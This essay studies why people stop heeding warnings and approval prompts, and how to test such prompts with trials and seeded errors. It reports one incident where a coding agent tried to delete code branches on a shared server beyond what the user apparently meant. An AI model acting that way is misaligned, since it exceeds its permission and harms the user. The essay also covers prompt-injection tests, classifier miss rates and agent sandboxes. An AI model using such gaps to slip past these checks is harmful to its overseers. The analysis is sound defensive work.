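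People ignore some security warnings more often than others. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by Google Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about a site's security certificate, but only about a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake sites. Certificate warnings often appear because the owner of a harmless site has set it up badly, so users probably had better reason to dismiss them. Design may matter too, since Firefox users clicked through only a third of certificate warnings.

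### Drivers who answered the reminder

A car with partial automation steers, brakes and accelerates by itself but needs a driver who is ready to take over, so most such cars remind drivers to pay attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by car insurers, published a study of 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot before and drove with it for a month. Over more than 12,000 miles they received nearly 3,900 reminders, about half of them while they already had a hand on the wheel.

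If a driver does not respond, the reminders become more insistent. This happened less than half as often by the end of the month, because drivers responded sooner. Their responses suggested that the reminders were working better, but drivers also spent more time looking away, doing other things or with both hands off the wheel in the seconds around each reminder. They had learned when a response was due and could give one without paying much attention to the road.

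The car measured wheel movement, which is only an indirect sign of attention. In 2024 the Institute also rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and gave 11 its lowest rating. Its criteria call for monitoring both the driver's gaze and hands. These checks are harder to satisfy absent-mindedly, though a driver can still look at the road while thinking about something else.

### Approval requests from AI agents

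An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as producing text. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before most of these actions, so a developer might answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Nearly all the published figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in people letting its agent work uninterrupted.

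Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of permission requests. Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Many users had also reduced the number of requests themselves. About half had written standing rules that allowed some commands to run without asking, and these rules were often so broad that they covered almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off altogether.

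To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

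That decline is consistent with habituation, though the testers who had answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who worked fastest. The low refusal rate is harder to dismiss, but the testers were hired and had no project of their own to lose, so developers working on their own code might do better.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% to around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages).

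Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people were catching dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users also chose to keep using the product, and some may have trusted it more from the start.

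### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

If 8 of a day's 400 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the total. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 12 requests. Those could be the 8 dangerous ones and 4 harmless ones, or 12 harmless ones, with all 8 dangerous requests approved.

To tell these reviewers apart, an organisation needs to know how many requests were dangerous, and what share of the dangerous and of the harmless requests each reviewer refused. It also needs to know what happened after the wrong approvals, since some mistakes are easy to undo, and whether the reviewer had enough information to decide. In one Anthropic incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent tried to delete versions on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A reviewer who didn't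 have that distinction in mind could have read the whole command and still approved it.

The testers measured the share of dangerous requests that reviewers refused, which the approval rate leaves out. Their result is the better evidence of careless review, although it applies to one type of reviewer and one set of planted commands.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They may well do so, because a plan describes the whole job and appears once. But users can also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach. The rejection rate does not measure how many faulty plans users accept, and in the experiment described earlier, people accepted some AI-written plans with planted errors.

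### Replacing approval of every action

Anthropic first tried to reduce interruptions with a sandbox, a set of enforced limits on what the agent can reach. The limits specify which folders and network addresses the agent may use, and it can work within them without asking permission (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic reports that this cut permission requests by 84% in its own use.

On a day with 400 requests, 64 would remain. If these included all 8 dangerous requests, the share of warranted prompts would rise from 2% to 12.5%, about as high as with the detector that produced 45 prompts, and every error would still be flagged. This depends on the sandbox's limits being in the right place. Anthropic warns that a sandbox reduces the damage from a breach but does not remove the risk, since an agent with network access can still leak anything it can read.

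In March 2026 the company added automated screening, which it calls auto mode. Actions that only read or search go ahead unchecked. Edits inside the project folder also go unchecked, because developers keep a history of those files and can see and undo each change. A second AI model, called a classifier, checks all other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something dangerous.

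The classifier's two stages show the same trade-off as the day in the worked example. A quick check flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check of everything flagged reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. If 5 actions in 1,000 are dangerous, the quick check alone would raise about 89 flags per 1,000 actions, of which 5% would be correct. Using both checks would reduce this to about 8 flags, of which half would be correct.

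The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could easily be 10% or 25%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

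The classifier caught 89% of the planted commands, while 13.6% of the testers refused them. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so asking them to check what it had passed would barely have helped. Anthropic doesn't give the false-alarm rates for this experiment, which matter because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command.

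Data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

Outside firms have tested the screening with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In another evaluation, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models without screening,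 so most of that result comes from the models' own resistance.

The same test provides better evidence about screening for OpenAI's competing agent, Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when its automatic reviewer was on. Anthropic commissioned the test, the attacks were first tuned against an Anthropic model, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. The drop still suggests that automated screening can stop many attacks without a person approving every action.

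Much of the review has moved to milestones. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, engineers let the agent work and then review the finished changes. This suits code, which a developer can inspect before it takes effect, but not an email to a customer or the deletion of the only copy of a file. In Anthropic's sample of actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If a developer's 400 actions had the same mix, requiring approval only for the irreversible ones would mean about three requests a day. However, an AI model made that classification, and a system that misjudges which actions are irreversible will request approval for the wrong ones.

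The agent can also stop to ask for clarification. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like other prompts triggered by low model confidence, these questions don't help when the agent is confident but wrong.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and small-team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

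### Choosing among the remedies

The simplest remedy is to remove prompts that serve no purpose. At the teaching hospital with 38,409 severe alerts, one combination of blood-thinning drugs accounted for almost half of them, so correcting a single rule could have removed thousands. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before it retired the irrelevant ones and 86% of those that remained. This modest improvement suggests that cutting a few bad alerts does not quickly restore attention. Before removing a prompt, a hospital should check which errors the prompt has led people to correct, since those errors will then go unflagged.

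Grading prompts by severity lets a hospital interrupt people only for the most serious problems. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* lists four forms of alert: a passive alert needs no response, a soft stop needs only to be closed, a hard stop requires a response before the prescriber can continue, and a pre-filled default puts a suggested amount in the order. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared alerts with and without severity grading. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software graded them and 34% where it did not, according to the summary in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

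An acceptance rate of exactly 100% may be due more to a software rule than to clinicians' attention, because if the software refuses the worst combinations, every alert about them counts as accepted. The two hospitals could also have differed in other ways. The alerts at the teaching hospital, which were mostly overridden, were all labelled "very severe", but the label described how serious the interaction is in general, not how likely it was to harm the particular patient. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* notes that experts also disagree on how many severity levels there should be.

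Batching combines several interruptions into one. A hospital doctor interviewed about alert fatigue wanted a single alert once all of a patient's blood tests were back, instead of keeping track of them himself or herself. Approving a plan works similarly, because one decision covers many later actions. But a reviewer who sees twenty items together may approve them all after reading three. Batching works best when the items all bear on one decision, as a patient's test results do, and none of them is urgent.

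Hard stops can work, but only if they are rare and correct. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines them as alerts that prevent an action altogether or require a third party to permit it, which is stricter than the North Carolina study's definition. TechTarget's report on the review mentions a study whose researchers thought clinicians had accepted hard stops because they were infrequent. Strom told HCPLive that hospitals should use them "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The hard stop that blocked an antibiotic because of the risk of bleeding needed a fast route for exceptions, since a patient might need the drug urgently, and somebody responsible for making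 sure the patient got it.

Taking the decision away from the person can achieve the most, because people can't habituate to a prompt they never see. Hospitals did this when they removed concentrated potassium from their wards, and a sandbox does it by blocking actions outside an agent's limits. The organisation needs either a limit it can set in advance or an automated check it has tested for missed errors and false alarms. No such limit exists for the doctor's X-rays, since any image could show a fracture. The hospital can still take some decisions away from her, for example by automatically sending every image of an older patient with brittle bones to a radiologist before the patient goes home. She would then see no prompt for those images, but the radiologist would have more to read.

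## Testing whether the prompt works in use

Experiments done elsewhere can suggest what an "Are you sure?" box will do, but the hospital needs a trial with its own doctors to find out. The trial has to compare readings with the box against readings without it over the same period. In a before-and-after comparison, any improvement that came from new software or more experienced staff could be mistaken for an effect of the box.

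### Running the trial

1. Record the doctor's answer before the box opens and again after she closes it.
2. Establish the right answer for a random sample of cases, including ones where the doctor and the software agreed, using someone who does not know which cases had the box.
3. Count corrections as a share of the wrong first answers, and reversals as a share of the right ones.
4. Measure over-reliance as the share of wrong labels that the doctor accepts, and under-reliance as the share of right labels that she rejects.
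5. Log the time she spends on the whole case and on the box.
6. Ask her about her workload at the end of each session.
7. Let chance decide which cases, sessions or doctors get the box, and take the same measurements where it does not appear.

Randomising by case needs the fewest cases. After the doctor enters her first answer, the software randomly determines whether the box opens. But a doctor who has just had to look again may read the next image more carefully too, which would make the box seem less useful than it is.

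Randomising whole sessions or doctors largely avoids this problem. It can also show whether doctors take less care over their first answers when they know that the box will follow. If those answers are wrong 7% of the time with the box and 5% without it, the box has to add a net two right answers per hundred readings to offset the extra errors.

The time log is of little use without the error counts. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that some of the time people appear to save is time someone else will spend finding their mistakes. The log should also include cases that never needed a decision. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer records of 75 health professionals in New York over 11 months. The software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response, so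 it created extra material to review.

### The NASA Task Load Index

The usual measure of workload is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. Hart and Staveland based it on 16 experiments in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, whose tasks ranged from simple laboratory exercises to aircraft simulation. People rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100 in steps of five. In the original version, they also compare the aspects in all 15 possible pairs and choose which of each pair contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an aspect becomes its weight.

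A doctor might answer like this after a session:

| Aspect | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 |
| Performance (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 1 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 |

The weighted average is 66, but the plain average, known as the raw score, is 50. The hospital therefore has to choose a method before the trial and keep to it. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) found 29 studies that compared the two. The raw score was more sensitive in some studies, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in others, so it is a reasonable choice because it is simpler.

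A single score is weak evidence of whether a doctor has too much to do. Hart notes that ratings depend on what people were doing just before and on the range of tasks they have in mind, and that there is no accepted score above which workload is too high. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, add that the scale is not linear, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more work than 60. They cite a review of 556 papers with an average score of 42, and another review in which two groups who did nothing but wait scored 12 and 15. In their own experiment with computer tasks, they found little evidence that the index was sensitive to differences in workload or agreed with a newer questionnaire. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether the six ratings can sensibly be combined into one score.

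The index is still useful for comparing the same doctor's sessions with and without the box if the hospital looks at the six ratings separately. If the box raises time pressure by 15 points and lowers frustration by 15, the raw score does not change. Each session needs to have the box on every image or on none, because a doctor who saw it on half of her images cannot easily say how much of her tiredness it caused. A high score doesn't always mean that she has too much to do, since Hart points out that boring periods of monitoring can feel very demanding.

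### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error that the hospital places among real cases to measure how many errors its doctors catch. Airports do the same by inserting threat images into baggage scans.

Biro and colleagues deliberately put errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 primary care doctors each reviewed 18 messages in a simulation, and four of the drafts contained an error. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with it adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error.

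Such results apply to real work only if the seeded errors resemble real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The seven errors that no system found were all places where Litvak had deleted information. As *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains about legal drafts, nothing in the text points to what is missing, so the reviewer has to redo the work to find it.

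People may be about as good at finding omissions as factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors in Biro's experiment caught about a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of factual errors. The hospital should still include omissions in its test, because a test with only wrong statements cannot show how doctors handle missing information. It could copy mistakes from its own records, but somebody has already noticed those, so they may be easier to find than the rest.

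Seeding also makes errors more common, which can make people search harder. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion once a week may be less alert than those who see one in every three or four images.

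Doctors may also learn to recognise the seeds, for instance because the seeds always appear early in a shift or use the same few images. Doctors then catch more seeds but miss as many real errors as before. Using new seeds at irregular intervals makes this less likely.

The most serious hazard is that someone acts on a seed. A false "no fracture" in a real patient's record could lead staff to send that patient home. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a separate test system for patient messages, which keeps trial material away from patients, but doctors using it know they are being tested. If the hospital seeds live work instead, the software has to withdraw each case as soon as the doctor answers, and a named person should count the seeds in and out each day, as a surgical team counts sponges. The hospital should not seed any step where someone could act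 on the answer before the software withdraws the case.

### How many errors a trial needs

Suppose doctors miss 50% of errors without the box, and the hospital hopes that the box will reduce this to 35%. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of errors needed in each arm (the cases with the box or those without it) is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the fall if it is real. The formula gives about 167 errors per arm for a fall from 50% to 35%, and about 1,560 per arm for a fall from 50% to 45%.

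The hospital needs 167 errors in each arm. If 5% of real cases contain an error, it must collect about 3,300 cases per arm to get them. Someone then has to establish the right answer for nearly 6,700 cases across both arms, which would take about 560 hours at five minutes each.

Seeding removes most of that work, because the hospital already knows the answers. If one case in 50 is a seed, a department that makes 400 decisions a day can collect the 334 seeds for both arms in about 42 working days. With one case in ten, it would take just over eight days, but errors would then be far more common than in normal work.

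Seeded errors cannot measure reversals, where a reviewer changes a right first answer to a wrong one. The trial needs about 1,140 right first answers per arm to detect a rise in the reversal rate from 2% to 4%. A test with 167 seeded errors and 167 ordinary cases per arm would probably miss that rise, which could be enough to make the prompt harmful.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If the hospital randomises by doctor, 20 errors reviewed by one doctor give it less information than 20 errors reviewed by 20 doctors. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per doctor and ρ measures how alike one doctor's results are. With 20 errors per doctor and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the hospital needs about 326 errors per arm, or about 6,500 cases without seeding. Errors in the same document can also be related.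 *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) allows for this by calculating margins of error with each paper, rather than each planted error, as the unit.

### Signs of token review

The log can show much sooner than error counts that people are not really reviewing the files. A reviewer who makes 400 decisions in seven hours has an average of 63 seconds for each. If each file takes two minutes to read, she has time to read only about half of them. Kovrr, a software vendor, suggests a similar comparison between the number of recorded reviews and the time available for them.

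Identical written reasons are a weaker sign, because "no fracture line seen" may be true of hundreds of images. They are more worrying when the same phrase appears on seeded errors. Approval rates should also vary with difficulty. If the software is wrong on 2% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, a reviewer who approves 97% of both is almost certainly missing errors in the hard cases. Equal reading times are weaker evidence, since people checking emissions figures spent as long on correct figures as on wrong ones and still caught most of the simple errors.

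A prompt can also make people change more answers without making them better at choosing which ones to change. Suppose doctors who see a prompt correct 10% of their wrong readings and spoil 2% of their right ones, and a more insistent prompt doubles both rates, to 20% and 4%. Either prompt reduces errors only if more than about 17% of the initial readings are wrong. In a department where 5% are wrong, the more insistent prompt doubles the corrections but also doubles the net loss, from 14 right readings per 1,000 to 28.

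### Misleading ratings and averages

In Biro's experiment, 75% of the doctors considered the AI drafts safe and 80% agreed that they reduced cognitive workload, although most of the doctors missed each error. People cannot account for errors they did not notice, so a satisfaction survey is least informative about the failures that matter most. A low rating can be just as misleading. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked least.

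Average accuracy can stay the same even when the kinds of mistakes people make change a lot. Suppose the software mislabels 50 of 1,000 images. Without the box, doctors accept 30 wrong labels and reject 20 right ones. With it, they accept 15 wrong labels and reject 35 right ones. They make 50 mistakes either way, so accuracy stays at 95%, but over-reliance has halved and under-reliance has nearly doubled. If most of the wrong labels were "no fracture", the box prevented many missed fractures but caused more false alarms.

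### Fading effects and lasting skill

Most experiments on AI advice last one session, as de Jong points out, so they cannot show whether a prompt still works months later. Studies of other alerts suggest that a prompt's effect may fade. The warfarin block worked best in its first three months, and doctors' responses to alerts about a clinical trial fell over 36 weeks.

De Jong also suggests that prompts could weaken the habit they are meant to support. A doctor who gets used to reconsidering when a prompt appears may stop doing so on her own. If the hospital then changed its software and the prompt disappeared, she might not reconsider at all. This concern is plausible, but it is not a finding.

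There is better evidence that AI help itself can make people do worse when they later work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials on arithmetic and reading comprehension in which people who lost access to AI after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This might be a brief slump rather than a loss of skill. The paper also cites a study in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse alone, though a version designed as a tutor partly prevented the harm.

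*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether content was real or fake. The AI helped while it was available, but participants became worse at spotting fakes on their own, though not at recognising real content. Passive agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% by the fourth week. The same pattern in a reviewer would be easy to overlook, because she would still handle correct outputs well.

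How people use the help may matter as much as how long they have it. De Jong describes a study by Riedl and Bogert, who tracked chess players over time and found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they used AI feedback. The players chose how to use it, so the more ambitious ones may have used it differently. De Jong also mentions a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system despite recognising its flaws. Such studies measure trust and reliance, not whether people can still do the work alone.

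To measure skill, researchers usually test people before they use AI, while they use it and after they lose it, according to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). The hospital could have each doctor read 40 old X-rays before the trial and equally difficult sets three and six months later, all without the software or the box. It would need to compare doctors who have both the software and the box with those who have only the software. Otherwise, it could blame the box for a loss of skill that the software caused.

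### Keeping, narrowing or removing a prompt

A prompt is worth keeping for a kind of case if corrections outnumber reversals by more than chance would explain, and if each extra right decision takes less time than a wrong one would waste. If only some kinds of case pass this test, the organisation should limit the prompt to those. It should remove the prompt where reversals outnumber corrections, or where a trial of the planned size finds no worthwhile gain.

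The figures in this example are invented. An insurer has 20 reviewers checking a program's recommendations to pay or refuse claims. A box asks them to click on the policy clause that decides the claim. For eight weeks, the insurer randomly turns the box on or off for each half-day session. Auditors then determine the right decision for 4,000 claims from sessions with the box and 4,000 from sessions without it. Reviewers' first answers are wrong 5% of the time in both groups, so expecting the box has not made them careless. Without the box, they almost never change an answer.

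| Claims with the box | Routine | Complex | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Wrong first answers | 64 (2%) | 136 (17%) | 200 (5%) |
| Corrections | 12 | 54 | 66 |
| Reversals | 38 | 13 | 51 |
| Net change in right decisions | −26 | +41 | +15 |
| Time on the box, at 45 seconds each | 40 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours |

The margin of error on each net change is roughly twice the square root of the number of corrections plus reversals, and somewhat more if results cluster by reviewer. For all claims, the net change is 15, give or take 22, so the gain could be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, each extra right decision takes 3 hours and 20 minutes.

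For routine claims, the net change is −26, give or take 14, so the insurer should remove the box. For complex claims, it is +41, give or take 16, with about 15 minutes spent for each extra right decision. Lijo calls this kind of figure a break-even defect cost. The box saves time overall if correcting a wrong decision on a complex claim would take more than 15 minutes, which it almost certainly would.

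The reliance figures support keeping the box on complex claims. The software was wrong on 160 of these claims. Reviewers accepted 110 of the wrong recommendations before the box opened and 64 afterwards, while the number of correct recommendations they rejected rose only from 26 to 31. Time pressure ratings averaged 62 in sessions with the box and 48 in sessions without it, which is another reason not to show it on every claim.

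The insurer had divided claims into routine and complex before the trial. If it had searched the results for a group that benefited, it would have needed to test that group again on new claims, because among many small groups a few will look good by chance.

Removing the box from routine claims does not deal with the 64 wrong decisions among them. The insurer might use the 40 hours it saves to have a second person check a sample. It should not stop reviewing routine claims altogether unless it can show that the software rarely gets them wrong. By Lijo's arithmetic, the insurer would need to audit about 600 recommendations and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%.

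On complex claims, the insurer keeps the box but leaves it out of one session in five, so that it can compare results with and without it. Three months later, the next 800 complex claims with the box again include 136 wrong first answers. Reviewers make only 30 corrections and 14 reversals, and they spend 15 seconds on the box instead of 45. Half of their clicks are on the same clause. The net gain has fallen from 41 to 16, but each extra right decision takes only 12 or 13 minutes, so the box still passes the test. The insurer should keep it while trying a question that is harder to answer by habit, and remove it if corrections fall to about the number of reversals.
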